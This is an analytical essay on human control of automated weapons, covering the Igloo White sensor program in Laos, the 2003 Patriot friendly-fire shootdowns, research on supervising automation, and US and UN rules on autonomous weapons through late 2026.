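Young (2021), in *The Limits of Command and Control*, a doctoral thesis on SAGE and the Laos program, argues that manual work "proliferated" as the Air Force automated. In his account, operators put information into a form the computer could process and vouched for what came out, including the figures for how well the whole system performed. Historians have often presented both systems as examples of war run by computation, which Young argues overlooks the people who made the computation possible.

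In the Laos case he concentrates on the photo interpreters and systems analysts who collected and verified the data behind official categories such as "vehicular activity" and "truck kills." The T on the printout fits his argument because it recorded one man's opinion of a noise but looked like a computer detection. Truck kills also depended on someone's judgment that a flash in the dark or a shape in a photograph should be counted.

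Young's evidence is what he calls grey media, the technical and administrative documents that the military and its contractors produced for their own use. He reads them closely to learn how they standardized the work and divided it between people and machines. This approach draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions exercise power through the categories and procedures they establish. It works well for showing how "truck kill" became an official fact that officers could add up and compare.

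A close reading of the paperwork is less suited to showing what happened on a particular night. A procedure may require an analyst to check a doubtful signal against the audio, but it doesn't show whether he did so at three in the morning while tracking two convoys. The paperwork also can't establish how many trucks were destroyed. That would require evidence from outside the reporting system, such as North Vietnamese records of losses.

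The claim that manual work grew is also partly about quantity, so testing it would require figures for staff and hours before and after automation. Igloo White created new jobs, such as planning sensor strings and listening to microphones. But much of this was work that nobody had done before, so it doesn't show that finding one truck took more labor than when pilots patrolled the roads. Young also chose his two systems because they were important cases of automation, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other systems.

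Even if he is entirely right about the labor, more human work doesn't necessarily mean more human control. The people in the Laos program kept the system running and made its results official, but that doesn't show that they could recognize a bad target.

### People at every step, with one source of evidence

By the usual definition, Igloo White kept people in the loop at several points, because no aircraft attacked unless one person had accepted the target and another released the bombs. But several checks are a strong safeguard only if they are independent. If five people check a target independently, and each would miss a mistake half the time, all five miss it about 3 percent of the time. If the other four rely on what the first one concluded from the sensors, the mistake gets through about half the time.

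The Laos program was often closer to the second case. The controller trusted the interpreter, who trusted the sensors, and the command post and the pilot trusted both men. The analysts could compare sensors, for example by using a microphone to correct a false reading from a seismic sensor. This helped them rule out frogs and thunder, but it was much less useful for finding out what a truck was carrying or who was driving it, because no printout could show that. The duty officers of 1979 could check a false display against radars and satellites that the fault hadn't affected. A Flasher strike through cloud often had no comparable independent check.

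The analyst saw numbers, letters and a moving line on a map, somewhat as a SAGE operator saw symbols, but he had more time than a SAGE Weapons Director facing a low-flying bomber. A truck moving at 15 miles an hour would take 14 minutes to pass eight sensors spaced half a mile apart. He could judge well whether the activations came from traffic, especially if he knew the road and the habits of each sensor. He had much less chance to learn whether his targets had been worth bombing, because most Flasher strikes gave him no results. The RAND crews and Adams's subjects, by contrast, had improved because someone told them how they had done.

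An analyst's authority depended on his job. A Sparky controller could reject a target or call for a strike, while an ordinary monitor could only pass on a report. Either could prevent some mistakes by dismissing a doubtful signal. So the analyst was effectively in the loop when separating trucks from noise, but not when determining what those trucks were or whether the bombs had hit them.

A Flasher pilot using LORAN had less information. He received a place and a time, and might see only darkness or cloud when he got there. He had to fly straight and level for at least the last 30 seconds so that LORAN could give an accurate release point. He could judge whether he was in the right place, but not whether the truck was there. He could withhold his bombs, but usually had no evidence that would give him a reason to. An A-6 crew had more information, because its radar might show that something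 was moving on the road, though not what it was.

The Panther pilots, who attacked by eye, came closest to passing all four tests. They could look for a truck themselves and refuse to attack if they didn't find one. From December 26, 1969, to January 9, 1970, they destroyed or damaged 21 percent of the targets they attacked. But they could work only in clear weather, and their slow aircraft were vulnerable to antiaircraft guns. The Air Force moved them to another area in December because of these problems and ended their flights on January 9.

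## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the theory of supervising automation

In 2003, the Army's Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. Ten days later the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the Patriot launched against it hit the F/A-18. People took part in both decisions, but like the pilots who bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail through cloud, they had little to check their orders or displays against. One officer apparently didn't realize that his order would fire anything.

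### From recommending a shot to taking it

Antiaircraft guns needed little central control because each crew fired at whatever threatened it. Missiles were too expensive to use that way. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a commander wanted the best-placed battery to fire one or two missiles at each bomber, and he had to avoid hitting friendly fighters. From the late 1950s through the 1970s, the Army used two computer systems for this, first Missile Mentor and later Missile Minder. Both carried orders and status reports over data links. Missile Minder also recommended which battery should fire at which target, and its operators could let it generate the commands for an entire air battle.

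Patriot, which entered service in January 1984, had this decision-making logic in the weapon system itself. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A crew can therefore move from in the loop to on the loop by switching modes.

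An engineer told John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that the contractor had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once someone gave it permission to start. That made sense in a nuclear war, but Patriot had to work at much lower altitudes, where it was easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode, but changed its policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

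Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called the operator's new job supervisory control. The person sets goals for an automatic process, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the computer handles the details. Sheridan had developed the idea for controlling distant spacecraft, which can't wait minutes or hours for each instruction from Earth. He also ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it ignores the operator. The Army's air defense systems fit this scale fairly well, although it doesn't mention air defense.

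| Level | What the computer does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Missile Minder's recommendations |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the operator approves | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | Patriot in automatic mode |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Patriot in automatic mode, if the crew has no time to react |

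Like the phrase "in the loop", the scale leaves out whether the person knows enough to decide well. If a crew approves every launch the computer recommends, moving from level 6 to level 5 changes nothing. Hawley goes further and calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system."

### One minute to judge a symbol

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of March 23, 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British inquiry's published summary, the pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, instantly killing both men aboard.

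The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display marked an aircraft flying straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. They sent it an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base without answering IFF queries met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the threat from Iraq. That would have helped more than asking the crew to be careful, because the symbol on their display didn't show how broad the criteria were.

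The crew could have caught the mistake if it had known what else was in the sky, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely by itself, not that it fired automatically.

IFF was the other possible check, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might have made little difference, though, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

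The published summary doesn't give the battery's engagement mode. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did approve the launch, requiring their approval didn't protect the Tornado.

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the strongest evidence that the crew could have prevented the accident. But waiting would have looked risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. According to the inquiry, the crew were fully trained, but their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

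The American and British investigators shared their evidence, but their public findings differed in emphasis. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and finds no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. It also largely clears the airmen of an early suspicion, based on reports mentioned in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that the Tornado missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The inquiry found that the airmen had followed the published speed and height procedures, which planners had written without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

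### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still choose a target, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2 the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own radar seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18.

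The official finding differed slightly from Hawley's account. A December 2004 Washington Post article, reposted by the AI Incident Database, reports that a military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's account is that the crews may never have known a jet was there. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had been warning against automatic mode for years. But his account explains how a missile launched at a ballistic target could hit a fighter, and he later discussed the case with members of the Army's investigating team.

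The tactical director was literally in the loop, since no missile could launch without his order, but he was not effectively in it because he didn't realize that the order would cause a launch. Either he didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or he forgot under pressure. Under the standby arrangement, a routine order to get ready had become an order to fire, but its wording didn't reflect that.

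An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he is probably right. Before the missile arrived, the director would have had to realize that he had caused a launch he didn't intend and then decide that the track was false. A separate command for "prepare but do not fire" would have been a better remedy than a reprimand.

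The equipment may also have been unreliable. Riggs (2004) asked in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation, whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. If radar interference regularly produced false tracks, crews needed to know that before the war, and it would have been wrong to tell them to trust the system.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the position these crews were in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as he can and leave them the tasks he can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, which tend to be difficult.

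The operator's most difficult task is taking over when something has gone wrong. He then needs more skill than usual, because the situation is unusual. But his skill declines when he doesn't use it, and he can't learn much about the process without acting on it and seeing what happens. Automation removes the easy, everyday work that would have prepared him for the emergency. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

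The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had one minute and an incomplete picture of the airspace.

Her objection to monitoring applies even to a well-rested expert. Designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. That person can't repeat the calculation in time, so he can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If he disagrees, it isn't clear whose answer should count. The commander with a veto in Edwards's scheme would have had the same difficulty.

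Bainbridge also said that even highly motivated people can't keep watching an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Adams's experiments suggest that this is too strong for displays with clear, fairly frequent signals. Poor vigilance doesn't explain the Patriot shootdowns either way. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," but the crews in the shootdowns had noticed the false missiles promptly and needed a way to question whether they were real.

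Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. According to Hawley and colleagues, the boards that examined the 2003 shootdowns similarly criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills rather than high-level judgment." A crew trained to fire whenever a certain symbol appears and IFF gets no reply is applying a rule that the computer could apply faster.

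She doesn't establish how much practice would have been enough, and she supports her argument with scattered studies instead of a single test. But she does firmly recommend that designers make the response automatic and reliable when a failure develops within a few seconds. If engineers can't do this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the system.

### Hawley's lessons for the Army

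General Vane's question led to a study of what had gone wrong. Hawley and colleagues used the term "undisciplined automation" for systems that engineers develop without proper attention to the people who will operate them. They expected two main problems: operators would lose awareness of the situation because they no longer handled each target themselves, and they would gradually lose skills they rarely used.

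The shootdowns are better evidence for loss of awareness than for loss of skill. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly lacked awareness, though missing radios and codes were partly to blame, and the tactical director lost track of the mode his batteries were in. There is less evidence that anyone had forgotten a skill. The crews did what the Army had taught them, but it had never properly taught them to question a track. After 1991, by Hawley's account, it had also put less experienced people in the crews and given them less training.

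Hawley and colleagues divided the knowledge operators needed into facts about air defense, tactical judgment about what to do, and the button-pushing needed to do it. Army courses covered the facts and the button-pushing but neglected judgment. They recommended repeated practice on realistic problems, with a review after each session and enough time to become expert. RAND had trained its air defense crews in much the same way half a century earlier.

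They also wanted operators to understand how the automation reached its results, when it was likely to fail, and who was responsible for each action. An operator who has worked manually can compare the computer's performance with his own. This training matters more when automation is more reliable, because operators are less prepared for its rare failures. Hawley and colleagues cite a command and control experiment in which failures did more harm when the automation was more reliable.

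A more awkward conclusion was that a supervisor needs fairly continuous and meaningful interaction with the system, although automation is usually meant to relieve him of it. Designers may have to give up some theoretical performance to keep people involved. Hawley and colleagues thought expert crews could get by with less involvement, because they rebuild their understanding faster after an interruption.

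By 2017 Hawley was less hopeful. The Army had added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It had also accepted that the system could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system. He had come to think that it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

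A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that his unpublished 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." The published version appeared in 2005, after the shootdowns, so it can't confirm what the 1992 paper predicted. But Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, warned that "clumsy" automation would reduce operators' awareness and skill. He expected them to be slow to notice problems and make decisions. In 2003 the crews acted fast, and the crew that shot down the Tornado would have done better to take more time. Hawley's general warning was right, but the officer overstated how much he had predicted.

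### An experiment in sharing the friend-or-foe decision

The Army had paid for research on this problem soon after Patriot entered service. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, report that Patriot gave each aircraft a weighted score based on factors such as speed, altitude and IFF response. They thought the officer in charge was unlikely to change the weights or overrule the result, although he could do either. They had also heard that crews were bored in automatic mode and lacked confidence in it. If so, Army crews came to trust it more over the next two decades, and the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown suggests that training contributed to the change.

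In the experiment, 24 people recruited from schools and universities in Virginia classified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each aircraft took about a minute to come within range. The computer used four clues, each of which was right 60 percent of the time. A fifth clue, the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared, was right 76 percent of the time, but the computer didn't use it. The participants had to learn its value from experience.

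They worked under three arrangements:

- In the manual condition, the participant identified every aircraft.
- In the override condition, the computer identified every aircraft and the participant could reverse its answer.
- In the screening condition, the computer identified an aircraft only if at least three of its four clues agreed, and asked the participant about the rest. He could still reverse its other answers.

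Each arrangement had an easy version, with six aircraft on the screen and a new one every 11 seconds, and a hard version, with 15 aircraft and a new one every four seconds. Participants earned six cents for each correct identification. The main analysis covered aircraft for which the computer's clues were evenly split, so the computer alone could only guess. The table gives the percentage of these aircraft for which people chose the better answer, the one the fifth clue favored.

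| Arrangement | 6 aircraft | 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6 | 61.3 |
| Override | 71.7 | 64.5 |
| Screening | 72.2 | 70.9 |
| Computer alone | 50.0 | 50.0 |

People improved on the computer's performance in every condition. With six aircraft, the arrangement made no reliable difference. With 15, performance fell in the manual and override conditions but hardly changed with screening. At this load, screening was clearly better than manual work, but its advantage over override was less certain (p = 0.074).

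The gains were smaller than they look, because the fifth clue was wrong 24 percent of the time. Someone who chose the better answer for 70.9 percent of the aircraft would have identified about 61 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for the computer. Chinnis and colleagues also report a test statistic of exactly zero for the effect of the heavier load on screening. This can't be right, because their averages differ slightly, but recalculating the statistic from their table still gives no significant effect.

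Screening probably worked mainly because it gave people less to do. About 35 percent of aircraft would have had evenly split clues, so in the hard version the computer would have referred an aircraft to the participant about once every 11.6 seconds, almost the same rate at which aircraft arrived in the easy version. This result is useful to a designer, but the main analysis left out a drawback. For about another fifth of the aircraft, three of the computer's clues pointed one way while the better fifth clue pointed the other. The computer labeled those aircraft itself, and a busy participant had no prompt to correct it.

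The Tornado was a case of this second kind. It met all the computer's criteria, so a screening system would not have referred it to the crew. The participants in the experiment could outdo the computer because they had information it didn't use. The Patriot crew might have had such information if the battery's communications equipment had arrived.

### Missiles that needed an automatic response

The strongest argument for automatic operation is the speed of a ballistic missile. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired at a target 150 kilometers away takes about three minutes to arrive. In that time the radar must detect it, the computer must predict its path, and the interceptor must reach the missile. Even Hawley, who has doubts about automation, considers this work too complex and too fast for people to do directly.

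Patriot successfully intercepted ballistic missiles in 2003. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Central Command spokeswoman said that Patriots had destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews did not fire at six others because of where the missiles were expected to land, so predicting the impact point also prevented some unnecessary shots. Hawley and colleagues say that crews used the fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring, in both Gulf wars. The count of nine comes from the military, and because Iraq fired no Scuds in 2003, it doesn't show how Patriot would have performed against longer-range missiles. Even so, each interception may have saved many more lives than were lost in the shootdowns.

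The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined the two shootdowns and a close call but still called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success," according to SpaceNews. The close call may have been the incident described in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. He calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Nine successes in 11 would be an excellent rate if the other two had been misses, but they brought down friendly aircraft.

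The need for speed also doesn't justify automating every part of an engagement. A computer can calculate the interception and choose the moment to fire while still requiring a person's approval, which takes a few seconds if that person already has the necessary information. Even those seconds may be too many when several missiles are approaching at once. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a single suspected anti-radiation missile and had a minute, which might have been enough for a useful check if they had had anything to check against.

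People can also make the fatal mistake when the computer is right. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense systems, includes both this shootdown and the Patriot incidents among its cases. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. The crew was already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and the captain had only minutes to decide. Unlike the Patriot crews, who relied too much on their computer's conclusion, the Vincennes crew would have avoided the disaster by reading their computer's data correctly.

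Friendly fire has continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen and narrowly missed a second jet with another missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to several factors and notes that the Houthis had attacked with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected.

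After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. People with a wider view of the airspace now provided the independent check that the Tornado crew had lacked. But a ballistic missile could easily land before a battery got permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to stop, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

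## US and international rules on human control of weapons, and evidence on whether people can meet them

The Air Force's order to the Patriot crews covered one weapon in one war. In 2012 the Department of Defense issued a general rule for weapons that choose their own targets, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on an international one. Both efforts call for human judgment, but neither specifies how much the person must know or how much time they must have to decide. Experiments suggest this gap matters, because people often abandon a correct answer when a computer recommends a wrong one.

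### What the US directive requires

The current US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). Its central sentence calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

That sentence is about design and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon, which the directive defines as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated, can comply. The directive has never required a human in the loop, although people often describe American policy that way.

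The department must also test hardware and software under realistic conditions and provide training and tactics for each system. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for instructions. The controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the state of the system and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. A display that made the launchers' automatic mode obvious might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003.

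The directive covers what the operator can see, whether he can judge it and whether he has the means to intervene. It is weakest on time, because it sets no minimum.

Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle manually, provided the weapons target objects and not people. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this description. The exemption is practical because these defenses already existed, but it removes an extra check from a kind of weapon known to have hit friendly aircraft.

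The US policy also binds only the Department of Defense, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out. It doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border agencies.

Critics have objected most to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the sentence among the ambiguities that the department failed to clear up in its 2023 revision. American diplomats had already argued, in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. That is reasonable, since a torpedo defense at sea and a drone over a town need different rules. But somebody then has to state the level for each weapon, and outsiders can't check whether anyone has done so, because the department doesn't generally publish its reviews.

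### Whether the directive still stands

The department revised the 2012 directive on January 25, 2023, but did not change the key phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that changing it would have been very significant because the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change."

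A larger change may be coming. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg News report. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) probably describes the same memorandum. The deadline would have fallen in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

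In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes today's practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating the action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." By the usual definitions, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

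A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements can both be true, since one describes the present and the other a possible future. The official's wording leaves unclear which decisions count as critical, and whether labeling a target hostile is one of them.

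The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

The Pentagon's organization is changing faster than the written policy. In December, Vincent (2026) reported on plans for a new command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command exactly two months before the memo came out.

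### "Meaningful human control"

The main alternative to "appropriate levels of human judgment" is "meaningful human control." Article 36, a small British organization that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013. Its argument started from a case that everyone would reject, in which a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the machine has found. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such cases, where a human is in the loop but controls nothing.

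Richard Moyes of Article 36 later set out what the phrase requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user must have accurate information about the purpose, the weapon and the surroundings. Somebody must be able to make a judgment and intervene in time, and there must be a way to hold people accountable. Apart from accountability, these requirements closely match the test for being effectively in the loop.

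Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that users need a "functional understanding" of the system, which is less than an engineer's knowledge. A Patriot crew wouldn't have needed the source code, but it would have helped them to know that the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a looser account in 2018. On their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. Its behavior must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it holds fire when a decent and informed person would want it to. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person, in design or in use, who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person needn't be at a console, which makes room for automatic defenses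 but makes the standard harder to check. It is much easier for an investigator to find out how much time an operator had than whether someone at a contractor's office understood the system.

### What governments agreed in September 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years, its group of experts adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement, which required the consent of every state in the group. The elements are not binding.

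The December 2025 version of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the adopted text refers to "control and human judgment". There was also a dispute about when a person must exercise control or judgment. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked governments whether control could be indirect, exercised before the system selects and engages a target. They seem to have accepted that it can. After the text was agreed, Italy's delegate described the human element as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

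The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, also explained which weapons the text covers. According to a United Nations machine transcript of the final day, he said that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. In his reading, the text covers a system if the people planning the attack name only a category of target and the system selects which objects in it to attack. The text does not apply if the planners have themselves picked a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have identified.

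The definition would probably exclude the Bomarc missile, because SAGE officers assigned each one to a particular track. It would probably include a Patriot in automatic mode, which attacks whatever its computer classifies as a ballistic missile. If so, the talks are partly about weapons that armies have had for forty years.

Governments interpret the same words very differently. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The other positions below come mostly from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

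| Government or body | Position on human control and new rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Praised the text on control and human judgment; wanted several more years of expert work; opposed new binding rules |
| Russia | Called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its form; saw no case for new restrictions |
| China | Welcomed the report; wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept |
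| India | Supported more discussion; warned against stigmatizing new technology |
| Austria, Brazil, New Zealand | Wanted negotiations on binding rules |
| Singapore | Open to binding rules, but thought them ineffective without the states that build the weapons |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Wanted binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

Very few governments reject human control of weapons in principle. Russia endorses it, and so does the United States, though in different terms. Governments disagree about whether outsiders may define it for them.

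Several delegations said they had given up a lot for the compromise. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control was missing. Brazil's complaint seems the most serious. Its delegate said that every earlier version had referred to the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable, but the final one did not.

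ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written a few weeks earlier, had urged governments to keep those requirements because the Red Cross thought they made control meaningful. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. That helps, but people could meet this requirement with a weapon they know is unreliable.

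The Red Cross also wanted to restore a restriction, dropped since the December draft, limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. An ordinary bus is a military target only while it carries troops, so an autonomous weapon released during that time might strike after the troops have left. The analysts who watched the Ho Chi Minh Trail faced a similar problem every night.

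### No treaty mandate in November

The treaty's members met from November 16 to decide what to do with the text. Human Rights Watch and two other groups had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations.

In the early hours of November 21, the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that it could also be seen as falling short. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*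 (2026), the experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and 163 states had voted in October for negotiating an instrument.

The 163 votes show broad support, but the Convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. Singapore's worry about a treaty without the main weapons-making countries is fair. However, a text that those countries could already accept may not change what they do.

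### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make explicit promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined a comparable statement.

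The American wording is better than the joint wording because it includes the word "informing". A promise about the final decision alone would not cover the officers lower in the chain of command who recognized the false alarm of 1979. An AI system that summarized all the sensor data into one assessment could remove their check without changing the president's authority. None of these statements includes a way for other governments to verify compliance.

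### Has air defense already lowered the standard?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, criticizes diplomats for treating autonomous weapons mainly as a future problem when militaries have operated automated air defenses for decades. Bode and Watts surveyed the automated features of 28 such systems and examined well-known disasters, including the Patriot incidents, the Vincennes shootdown, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

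Bode and Watts argue that practice has shaped the norm for human control. As engineers automated more of the engagement, operators went from directing it to supervising it. Bode and Watts consider the remaining job, checking a fast machine's conclusion with little information, minimal but impossibly complex. Each new system made this arrangement look more normal, and governments came to regard it as acceptable control without anyone having negotiated it. Diplomats who now want a high standard are therefore starting from one that practice has already lowered.

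They argue that to exercise meaningful control, an operator must understand the system's known weaknesses and how it makes targeting decisions, have an adequate picture of the situation around him, and be able to question the system instead of simply trusting it.

There is good evidence for the part about norms. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised air defense from extra review, treating it as a settled practice. Turkey's understanding of the September text fits the same pattern. Hawley, who worked inside the Patriot program and had no interest in treaties, reached much the same view of the operator's job.

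The disasters support the argument less consistently. Only the Patriot cases clearly involve a crew that accepted a computer's wrong classification or lost track of its automatic mode. The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their computer. Near Tehran, according to Iran, soldiers had failed to realign a launcher after moving it, so its operator got the airliner's direction wrong, and he couldn't reach his command post. Better information would have helped there whether or not the launcher was automated. A study that starts from disasters also can't show how often supervised systems work, or how often tired people working by hand would have done worse.

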